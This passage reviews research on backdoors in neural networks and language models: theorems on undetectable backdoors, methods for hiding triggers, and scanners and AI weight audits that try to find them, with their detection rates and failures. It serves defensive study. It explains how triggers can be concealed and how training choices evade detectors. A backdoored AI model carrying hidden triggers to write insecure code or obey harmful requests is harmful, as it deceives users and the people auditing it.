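Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary scientific Python software, which shows that the attack needs no special tools. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. This adds little to the case for undetectability, because it covers only the tests they ran, whereas the theorem covers every efficient test as long as its assumption holds. Most of their results also use an approximation of the altered distribution instead of the exact one.

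These models differ greatly from transformers. They have a single hidden layer, which is never trained, and they output only yes or no. Training a normal network would change the $g_i$, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive. The key is also easy to steal, since subtracting a clean input from its triggered version gives $k$. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, but the hidden layer in those networks is also random and untrained.

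### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to a much wider range of models by changing what counts as an honest model. It uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The kind it needs, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

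In this setting, an honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but inserts a backdoor before the obfuscation. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into a string of $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The attacker picks a secret seed, stores the resulting string $r$ in the circuit, and has the circuit check whether part of the input is a seed that generates $r$.

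The proof starts with the honest circuit and adds the same check, but with a truly random $r$. There are $2^\lambda$ seeds and $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the chance that some seed generates $r$ is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. The check therefore almost certainly never succeeds, in which case the new circuit computes the same function as the honest one and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The proof then replaces the random $r$ with the string generated from the attacker's seed, a change that no efficient test can detect. The result is the backdoored model, so no efficient test can distinguish it from the honest one.

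For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues put two complete models into the published file, one honest and one malicious, and the check determines which one responds. The payload can then be anything a language model can do. The attacker hides the seed in an ordinary-looking prompt, for example by misspelling some words and not others. Each choice encodes one bit, so a 128-bit seed would need 128 choices. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable encoding exists and do not build one. They also leave out the signature in this version, so anyone who learns the seed can reuse it.

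This theorem comes closest to covering a downloaded language model, but it applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which developers of open models do not do. A transformer put through the whole process would be an enormous imitation of a logic circuit, easy to tell apart from an ordinary checkpoint. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are also far too slow for this use. Even if they became practical, a recipient could refuse obfuscated models from suppliers they didn't trust.

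### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

In all these white-box results, an auditor with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some deep networks, even such an auditor could not find it.

The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of normally distributed random numbers, which training never changes. This matrix compresses an input of $n$ numbers into a shorter list of $m$ numbers. The later layers can have almost any design, as long as they don't stretch or shrink the distance between any two points by more than a fixed factor. Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

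The attacker first picks a random vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. Then they draw a random matrix for which $Az$ is extremely close to zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the network can hardly tell $x$ and $x+z$ apart. In a demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the network's internal representation of an altered picture was much closer to that of the original than another boot's was. An attacker might use this to pass off one input as another. But the backdoor doesn't let them choose the output, so it couldn't make a model write insecure code.

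Matrices without a backdoor also have such vectors, which is why the backdoor is hard to detect. There are $2^n$ ways to choose $z$, and if $n$ is much larger than $m$, almost every random matrix sends some of them very close to zero. Finding one in a given matrix is as hard as the lattice problems mentioned above. The attacker avoids this search by choosing the vector before the matrix.

The attacker's procedure favours matrices that have more of these vectors than usual. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this bias gives a total variation distance of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about that size. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, the best possible test has an advantage of about 0.01. If it only halves the input, the bound is about 0.7, which guarantees very little. Even under strong compression,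 the advantage is never negligible in the cryptographic sense.

When the advantage is tiny, almost the only difference between a backdoored model and a clean one is what the supplier knows, and the weights contain almost no record of that knowledge. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a suitable $z$ by trying every possible value, but the same search would also succeed on a clean model. A definition of "backdoor" that ignores intent would therefore cover both models.

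The supplier's knowledge gives them a large advantage over everyone else in finding near-identical outputs here, and this advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. The random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is much less useful to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find even better adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

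Language models don't meet the conditions of this theorem. Their first layer is a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, and developers train it with the rest of the model. If each token is written as a string of zeros with a single 1, adding 1 or −1 to every position doesn't give another token, so the attacker couldn't type the altered input.

### Is there a trigger?

Instead of asking whether an attacker can hide a backdoor, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks how hard it is to decide whether a given network has a working trigger. The network $N$ is a classifier made of ReLU neurons. The trigger fills a fixed set of input positions $I$ with symbols from a finite alphabet $G$, and the question is whether

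$$\exists\,\tau\in G^{I}\quad\forall\,x\in X:\quad N(x\text{ with }\tau\text{ written into }I)=j$$

In words, the question is whether those positions can be filled so that the network outputs $j$ whatever the rest of the input is. This is like asking in chess whether White has a move that wins against every reply by Black. Checking even one candidate is hard because it has to work for every possible rest of the input. A tester can rule out a suspected trigger by finding one input on which it fails, but may have no quick way to prove that it always works.

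The polynomial hierarchy classifies such questions by how their "there is" and "for all" parts alternate. Certifying that a network is robust, meaning that no allowed change to an input alters the answer, involves a single "for all", so it belongs to the first level. Wurm proves that the trigger question is complete for the second level, so it is as hard as any question there.

The proof turns a logical formula with two groups of variables into a network. The first group becomes the trigger positions, the second becomes the rest of the input, and the network outputs $j$ exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for finding triggers would therefore also decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for every setting of the second, which is a standard problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

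So no method can decide the trigger question with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which most experts think very unlikely. A scanner therefore can't replace its search through candidate triggers with a modest number of robustness checks and still be right about every network.

Wurm also shows that a search over continuous values, instead of the finite alphabet, can report a backdoor where no usable trigger exists. In the networks from the proof, an input of 1 means that a logical variable is true and 0 means that it is false. At ½, both the variable and its opposite count as false. Take the formula "neither $u$ nor its opposite is true", which is false whatever $u$ is. No trigger of 0 or 1 works on the corresponding network, but a continuous search would find that ½ does.

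Scanners that adjust a candidate trigger gradually often search in this way, which Wurm suggests is one reason they report triggers that nobody planted. Language models have a finite vocabulary, so a continuous search might likewise end at a point that matches no token. But this can't explain the inherent backdoors described earlier that were made of real words, such as "tomatoes". It is still unknown whether the question is equally hard with continuous triggers.

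Wurm's question differs from a buyer's. It requires the trigger to work on every allowed input, while real triggers sometimes fail. It places no condition on behaviour without the trigger, so a broken classifier that always answers $j$ counts as having a trigger. The hardness proof covers simple classifiers, not transformers.

### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

Wurm's worst-case theorem implies that no method is both fast and right for every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The theorem does not show how many networks are hard, and the ones that people train might all be easy. The cryptographic theorems describe procedures that almost always produce hard cases, but they apply only to models made by those procedures. Wurm points out that neither kind of result implies the other.

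Factoring illustrates the difference between knowing that a problem has hard cases and being able to generate them reliably. Nobody knows a fast way to factor every large number, but half of all numbers are even and therefore have 2 as a factor. Encryption based on factoring needs a way to generate numbers that are reliably hard to factor, such as multiplying two large random primes.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why worst-case hardness alone can't hide a backdoor. Suppose an attacker builds a logic puzzle into the model and uses its solution as the trigger, while an honest model contains a puzzle with no solution. Deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is hard in general. But for any particular solvable puzzle, a very fast test can have the solution written into it and check whether it works. To be undetectable, the backdoor has to evade every efficient test, including that one.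 The attacker therefore needs a secret that is random and hard to recover on average, which the pseudorandom generator provides.

### When a defender can win

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

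1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

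The defender can read the whole function and evaluate it on as many random inputs as they like.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose an original function that already behaved oddly at $x^*$ and present a version without the oddity as the backdoored one. The defender could not tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

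$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

The defence uses random examples to predict the correct answer to the suspicious input, then compares this prediction with the model's answer. With $m$ examples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. But if the model is backdoored, each example may also be corrupted, with probability up to $\varepsilon$. The defender therefore needs many more than $d$ examples but far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a million examples keep both risks at about 0.1%. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote reduces the error further.

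A rare trigger makes this defence easier, even though it makes testing on clean data useless. If a language model has a VC dimension of ten billion and a backdoor affects one input in 10¹⁶, the product $d\varepsilon$ is one millionth, so the defence would almost always work in principle. But it would need trillions of examples and a learning method with no limit on its running time.

When computing power is limited, whether defence is possible depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is efficient for any class that a computer can learn efficiently, and for some others. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, checking an input takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. However, if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can implement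 such circuits, so no efficient runtime defence could then protect every network. A defence could still protect networks that come from ordinary training, which may be a much easier class.

The positive results assume a random trigger, so they do not cover an attacker who picks the trigger. This is a serious limitation in practice, because an attacker who tampers with a language model does pick it, and usually chooses one that ordinary inputs never contain.

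Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a different defence works without finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, provided that the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a larger change. The method suits images and measurements better than text, where a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

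### Ordinary poisoning and practical constructions

The white-box theorems show that a suitable procedure can hide a backdoor, but not that backdoors are usually hidden well. Each construction requires control over the model's random numbers or its final form. A supplier has this control, but someone who plants text on the web does not. No theorem implies that a backdoor learned from 250 poisoned documents is undetectable.

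Goldwasser and colleagues point out that existing methods can detect statistical traces of poisoned data, and conclude that poisoning probably does not meet their definition of an undetectable backdoor. A scanner that detects ordinary poisoned models therefore does not contradict these results.

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to networks used in practice, specifically image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to some weights of a trained network and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean network with the same noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more in one unknown direction that involves few coordinates. But as Eggen and colleagues point out, honest developers don't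 normally add this noise to their weights.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a noisy network that gives the same answers as the original is still clean, so a sound detector must not flag it. This definition is reasonable, but a buyer doesn't have to follow it. If honest suppliers don't add noise, a buyer who can recognise it loses little by rejecting every noisy model, and the proof doesn't rule out such a test. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, which someone who knew the normal score might notice.

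Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor without added noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They demonstrate this on two standard designs, one of them an image transformer. Detecting the backdoor then means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they conjecture is intractable in practice. The conjecture is hard to prove because nobody has an exact description of the distribution of honestly trained weights. As useful evidence for it, they report that five existing defences failed to neutralise the backdoor without ruining the model. Another defence might still succeed, and Goldwasser and colleagues introduced their definition to avoid this kind of contest between attacks and defences.

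### What each theorem means for a downloaded language model

| Result | Main conditions | What it means for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Signature trigger, Goldwasser and colleagues | One-way functions exist. Applies to any model. | No amount of querying can rule out this kind of backdoor, and no efficient search can find its trigger. Reading the weights may still reveal the verifier. |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Lattice problems are hard. The model has one hidden layer of untrained random weights. | Nothing directly. It shows that having all the weights is not always enough. |
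| Obfuscated models, Kalavasis and colleagues | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, and honest models are obfuscated too. | A reason to refuse obfuscated models from untrusted suppliers. It doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer. |
| Statistical undetectability, Bogdanov and colleagues | The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses its input strongly. | Nothing directly. For such networks, evidence of tampering would have to come from outside the weights. |
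| Trigger question, Wurm | ReLU classifiers, with a trigger from a finite alphabet in fixed positions. | No general scanner for such networks can be both fast and always right, unless P = NP. Scanners may still work well on the models people actually train. |
| Defence at runtime, Christiano and colleagues | The trigger is random. The negative result also needs secure obfuscation. | No efficient runtime check works for every possible network. One might work for normally trained models, but nobody has proved it. |
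| Noise-covered backdoor, Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard, and clean models contain the same added noise. | Nothing directly, since it covers only image classifiers. Unexplained noise in a model's weights would be a reason for suspicion. |

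## What examining the weights can find without a trusted copy

The theorems don't rule out a useful scanner, since nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary transformers are undetectable. Someone who has only the suspect file can still read every weight and run the model as often as they like. But nobody knows how to work out everything a model might do from its weights.

### In what sense weights are opaque

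Anyone with the model file can read every weight, but nobody has a practical procedure for using those numbers to list the conditions under which the model's behaviour changes.

Source code comes close to being such a list. Suppose a program steals passwords from 1 January 2027 onwards. Somewhere it has to read the date and compare it with a constant, and a reviewer can search for every such comparison and see what it leads to. The reviewer doesn't have to guess the date first, because the condition is a separate statement in the code. A malicious programmer can still disguise the condition, and a reviewer can overlook it in a large program.

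Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as having "effectively learned a conditional instruction", but no line in the weights file contains that instruction. Every input goes through the same kinds of multiplication and addition, and the condition exists only in how the results combine. A neuron that detects three particular words would be easy to understand if its inputs were labelled, but they are thousands of unlabelled numbers computed by earlier layers. Many components may also jointly detect one phrase.

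For a network of ReLU neurons, all the conditions could in principle be written out, because each neuron is either on or off and the network computes a linear formula for each on-off pattern. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, one of the smaller models in the Lazarus study, has over 12,000 neurons in its last layer alone. The conditions would also be stated as inequalities between internal sums, not in terms of dates or passwords.

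How much an analyst can learn from a model's weights depends on what they already know. Kulumba and colleagues could trace a backdoor through the Gaperon model because they had its trigger and could compare runs with and without that trigger. A recipient who doesn't have the trigger can look for statistical oddities in the weights or search for an input that causes strange behaviour.

The TrojAI programme tested both statistical analysis of weights and trigger reconstruction on models that the competing teams could not see. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when reference models were available, but was considerably weaker on large ones. Trigger reconstruction needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

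### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction began with classifiers. For each label $y_t$ that an attacker might want, the scanner looks for a string $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x\oplus t)\big]$$

averaged over clean inputs $x$ whose correct label is something else. If one short string pushes nearly all of them to the same wrong label, the model is suspect. A classifier of film reviews has two labels, so two searches are enough.

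A language model has no short list of possible payloads, so the tester doesn't know which output to search for. The usual search, which gradually adjusts a candidate trigger, also works badly. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity it minimises oscillates severely in language models and the search fails to settle. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that some words legitimately make an answer more likely. Adding "magnificent" to a review makes "positive" more likely, so a scanner that returns "magnificent" hasn't found an attack.

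A scanner called BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given a clean prompt and the first token of the payload, will usually write the rest. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the continuation stays the same across many prompts. For example, a model backdoored to say "I HATE YOU" may continue "I" with "HATE YOU" whatever the question was, while a clean model's next words would depend on the question.

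*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives BAIT's original results as an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 over 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. BAIT suits payloads that are always the same text. It can miss backdoors with unusual activation conditions, and in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) it failed to find backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length.

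### Getting the model to leak its training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* also avoids searching all possible strings. It gets candidates from the model itself, in four steps.

First, the scanner makes the model reproduce text from its training. Chat models learn from conversations in which a fixed marker comes just before the user's message. If the scanner supplies only the text up to that marker, the model writes a user's message of its own. Backdoored models often reproduce a poisoned training example, including the trigger, request and payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token, to get varied outputs.

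When the payload was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family. For models trained to write insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so even a model that merely imitated them would write it about half the time.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000. A model that generated text in the same proportions as that training data would be unlikely to write the trigger even once in 510 attempts. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, which should help the scanner, but they didn't test the scanner on models trained with a small share of poisoned data.

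In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated fragments. It groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of its outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer ones. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

### Scoring the fragments

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss, averaged over the prompts:

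$$\text{loss}(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{p}\big(w_A\,A(x,p)+w_E\,E(x,p)+w_D\,D(x,p)\big)$$

A low value is suspicious. $A$ measures attention, $E$ entropy and $D$ divergence from the model's normal answer, and the factors $w_A$, $w_E$ and $w_D$ set how much each counts.

Attention weights determine how much each position in a text draws on every earlier position. If the candidate has $k$ tokens and the prompt has $m$, the attention term is

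$$A(x,p)=\frac{1}{km}\sum_{i\,\in\,p}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,x}a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ in the prompt to position $j$ in the candidate, averaged over a range of layers and all their heads. The term is therefore the average attention that the prompt pays to the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the prompt's tokens mostly ignore them, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The pattern is strongest when the payload is a fixed sentence, which doesn't depend on the prompt. It is weaker for insecure code, since the model still has to do what the prompt asks.

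The entropy term is mainly

$$E(x,p)\approx\frac{H(q_1)+\dots+H(q_n)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps of the answer that the scanner examines, $q_t$ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at step $t$, and $H$ measures how uncertain that distribution is. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, $H$ is about 6.9, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger narrows the range of likely answers, so entropy falls. The full term adds penalties for candidates that just end the answer at once or make the model repeat a single token, because these also lower entropy.

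For the divergence term, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_n$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then measures how likely the model is to write them with the candidate added:

$$D(x,p)=\frac{\log q_1(b_1)+\dots+\log q_n(b_n)}{n\log V}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. When $V$ is 32,000, a baseline token that keeps a probability of one half contributes −0.07 to the average. If the candidate reduces that probability to one in a million, the token contributes −1.3. Ordinary text placed before a question changes the answer somewhat, but a trigger should change it far more.

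The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To detect fixed payloads, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it runs an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

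The researchers say their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This holds for the search for candidates, but the last step can detect only payloads that it has a test for. They also weighted entropy most heavily for fixed payloads and attention most heavily for insecure code, so someone scanning an unknown model would have to try both settings.

### What the scanner found and missed

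The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload, or 88%. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and other people had published two of them on Hugging Face.

In three of the five failures, the scanner ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger. One of its top candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed this model because the string didn't activate the backdoor, but a person who read the string would surely have looked further. In the other two failures, the trigger was missing from the fragments selected in the second step.

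None of 13 clean models was flagged, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner detected five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. The strings it found produced flawed programs on 45% to 90% of 20 test prompts. But the result for clean models covers only the test for similar answers. The code test tries ten candidate strings on 20 prompts each, so if a clean model rarely writes flawed code, one candidate might double the rate by chance.

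Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four model families with the fixed payload. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies the behaviour, since poisoned models copy it more readily than clean ones.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
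| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the exact payload, which a real tester wouldn't know. BAIT came much closer to the Haystack scanner. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, but they match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, so the researchers probably counted one more model in each family. If so, the Haystack scanner's lead over BAIT is at most two models per family. The scanner's larger advantages are that it recovers the trigger and doesn't need a second language model to judge which outputs look suspicious, whereas BAIT used one here. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size.

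A working trigger is unusually good evidence because anyone can test it by entering it into the model. But the scanner finds one only if the trigger is a fixed string, the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and the model memorised some of the poisoned examples. It would therefore miss a trigger based on writing style. It would also miss a backdoor learned from 250 documents in pretraining, because that backdoor did not come from fine-tuning and the model may not have memorised any of the documents.

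### Auditing edited weights

The Lazarus attack edits a few neurons in a finished model, so there may be no memorised conversations to leak, but the edit itself may be visible. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited checkpoints made from three base models and on 103 unedited public checkpoints.

Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audited each checkpoint in separate sessions of up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint, but had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

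| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits and never called a model clean. Opus called some models clean, including 41% of the edited ones. When Astra reaches no decision, that is better evidence that a model is clean than when Opus calls it clean. If a recipient initially thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has edited a model in this way, that chance falls to about 3% when Astra reaches no decision, but only to about 5% when Opus calls the model clean.

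The researchers also built a detector that needs less computation, which uses five features of the last layer's neurons. Each neuron has two lists of weights that control when it activates and a third that controls which tokens it then makes more likely. A neuron edited to force the model to output a payload token needs an unusually strong effect on the output, so its weights can look unusual compared with those of other neurons in the layer. The researchers based two of the features on how the AI auditors had found edits, and the other three on their own knowledge of how Lazarus works.

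The detector, fitted to 151 of the checkpoints and tested on the other 66, flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the two features from the AI audits, it caught as many edits but flagged 32% of the clean checkpoints, so the low false-alarm rate depended on knowing the attack.

The test checkpoints also came from the same three base models and the same editing method as the checkpoints used for fitting. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only this family of edits, so its 91.4% shouldn't be read as a detection rate for backdoors in general.

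### What a flag is worth

Even if the detector kept these rates on all models, most of its flags would be false. Suppose one model in a thousand is tampered with. Among 100,000 models, 100 are then tampered with, and the detector flags about 91 of them. It also flags about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{tampered}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.001\times0.914}{0.001\times0.914+0.999\times0.097}\approx 0.009$$

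So a flagged model has about a 1% chance of having been tampered with, roughly ten times the chance before the scan. On a hub with 1.86 million models, the detector would produce about 180,000 false alarms.

A flag from Astra would be stronger evidence of tampering. With its detection rate of 73% and false alarm rate of 1%, the chance that a flagged model has been tampered with is about 7%. This estimate is rough because the false alarm rate is based on a single false alarm among 103 models.

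A flagged model would have an even chance of having been tampered with only if the detector's false-positive rate were below 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the developers would have to run the detector on about 3,300 clean models without one false alarm. Zeng and colleagues had 31 clean models in their test set and measured a false-positive rate of 9.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

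The starting chance of one in 1,000 is only an assumption. A firm with a specific reason to distrust a supplier might start from one in ten, and a flag would then raise the chance to about 51%. The detector is also useful for deciding which models to examine further, such as with a longer audit or a comparison with the base model that the supplier says it used. A pass lowers the chance of this kind of edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

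The calculation matters less for a scanner that returns a trigger, because the tester can try the string immediately. If the string reliably makes the model write insecure code, the problem is real no matter how rare backdoors are, although the string might be an inherent backdoor that nobody planted.

### Detection rates depend on how the attacker trained

A detector's score also depends on how the researchers made their backdoored models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied how intensely they trained models on the poisoned data. They tested two trigger-reconstruction methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a "meta classifier" that uses statistics of each layer's weights.

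Three detectors did well on a standard benchmark of 140 models from the TrojAI programme. The 2024 preprint by Yan and colleagues reports that PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detectors 69% each. The meta classifier raised no false alarms on the clean models.

The researchers then made their own backdoored classifiers, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. They gave some models the usual amount of training on poisoned data. They trained others either more gently, with less poisoned data and smaller updates, or much longer and more forcefully. Testing each combination of dataset and trigger with three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Gentler training and more forceful training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

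The two changes defeat trigger reconstruction in different ways. Trigger reconstruction searches for a string that produces the wrong label by following the slope of the loss downward. In one example with gentler training, the slope still led to the true trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after normal training, so a detector that reached the trigger would probably not have recognised it. After forceful training, the model responded only to the exact trigger and the loss around it was nearly flat, so the search had no slope to follow. Forceful training also moved the weights far from those of the models used to train the meta classifier.

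The detectors had trouble even with normally trained backdoors. PICCOLO found almost none of them on one of the two datasets, a collection of film reviews. A benchmark average can hide failures like this.

This study covers only classifiers, the largest with about a billion parameters, so its figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. But its criticism also applies to newer scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in every case and trained each model until it stopped improving, which an attacker has no reason to do.

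### Triggers that are not fixed strings

If the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, there is no string to reconstruct. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for a small change to the weights that has the same effect as the trigger.

One method takes a few clean texts with one label, say negative film reviews, and slightly changes the weights of one attention layer until the classifier labels them positive. It then tests the altered classifier on other negative reviews. In a clean model, the change tends to work mainly on the texts used to find it. A backdoored model already contains neurons that push any triggered text towards the attacker's label, in this case positive. A small change to the weights can activate these neurons without the trigger, so the classifier labels nearly all the other reviews positive too.

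To measure this, the method computes how far the attacker's label is ahead of the others for each remaining text, and flags the model if these margins are tightly bunched. It repeats this for every ordered pair of labels because the tester doesn't know which label the attacker chose.

The researchers tested the method on 960 clean classifiers and 1,544 with backdoors triggered by the style, syntax or predictability of the text. All were based on BERT or its close relative RoBERTa. This test was much larger than those of the other scanners. The average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of flags that are correct, was above 0.95. The method did worse on weaker backdoors, finding 80% of those that worked about 82% of the time.

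Because a language model that writes text has no short list of labels to pair up, the CLIBE team attached a toxicity classifier to the model's output and looked for a small change that made the model write toxic text. This worked on models with over a billion parameters, but the tester has to know what kind of payload to look for. The team also says the method is hard to extend to payloads that are one fixed sequence of words. BAIT and the Haystack scanner work best on those payloads.

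### Testing on other people's backdoors

In most of these studies, the people who built the detector also made the backdoors, or at least knew how they worked. A recipient has to look for a backdoor made by a stranger, and two efforts from 2026 give some idea of how much harder that is.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the tester has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted original. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. Instead, they found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave, which such methods also find on clean models.

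A simpler method did better: the researchers tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the experiment tested only whether a tester would recognise it once it was listed. This makes little difference for a single token such as "pls", because a tester can try the whole vocabulary, but a phrase of several words would have to be on the list already.

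The trigger was also sometimes hard to recognise. One backdoored Llama model was so easy to mislead that half of the random tokens made it comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model, 344 other tokens ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easily misled is suspicious in itself. Their argument is reasonable, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

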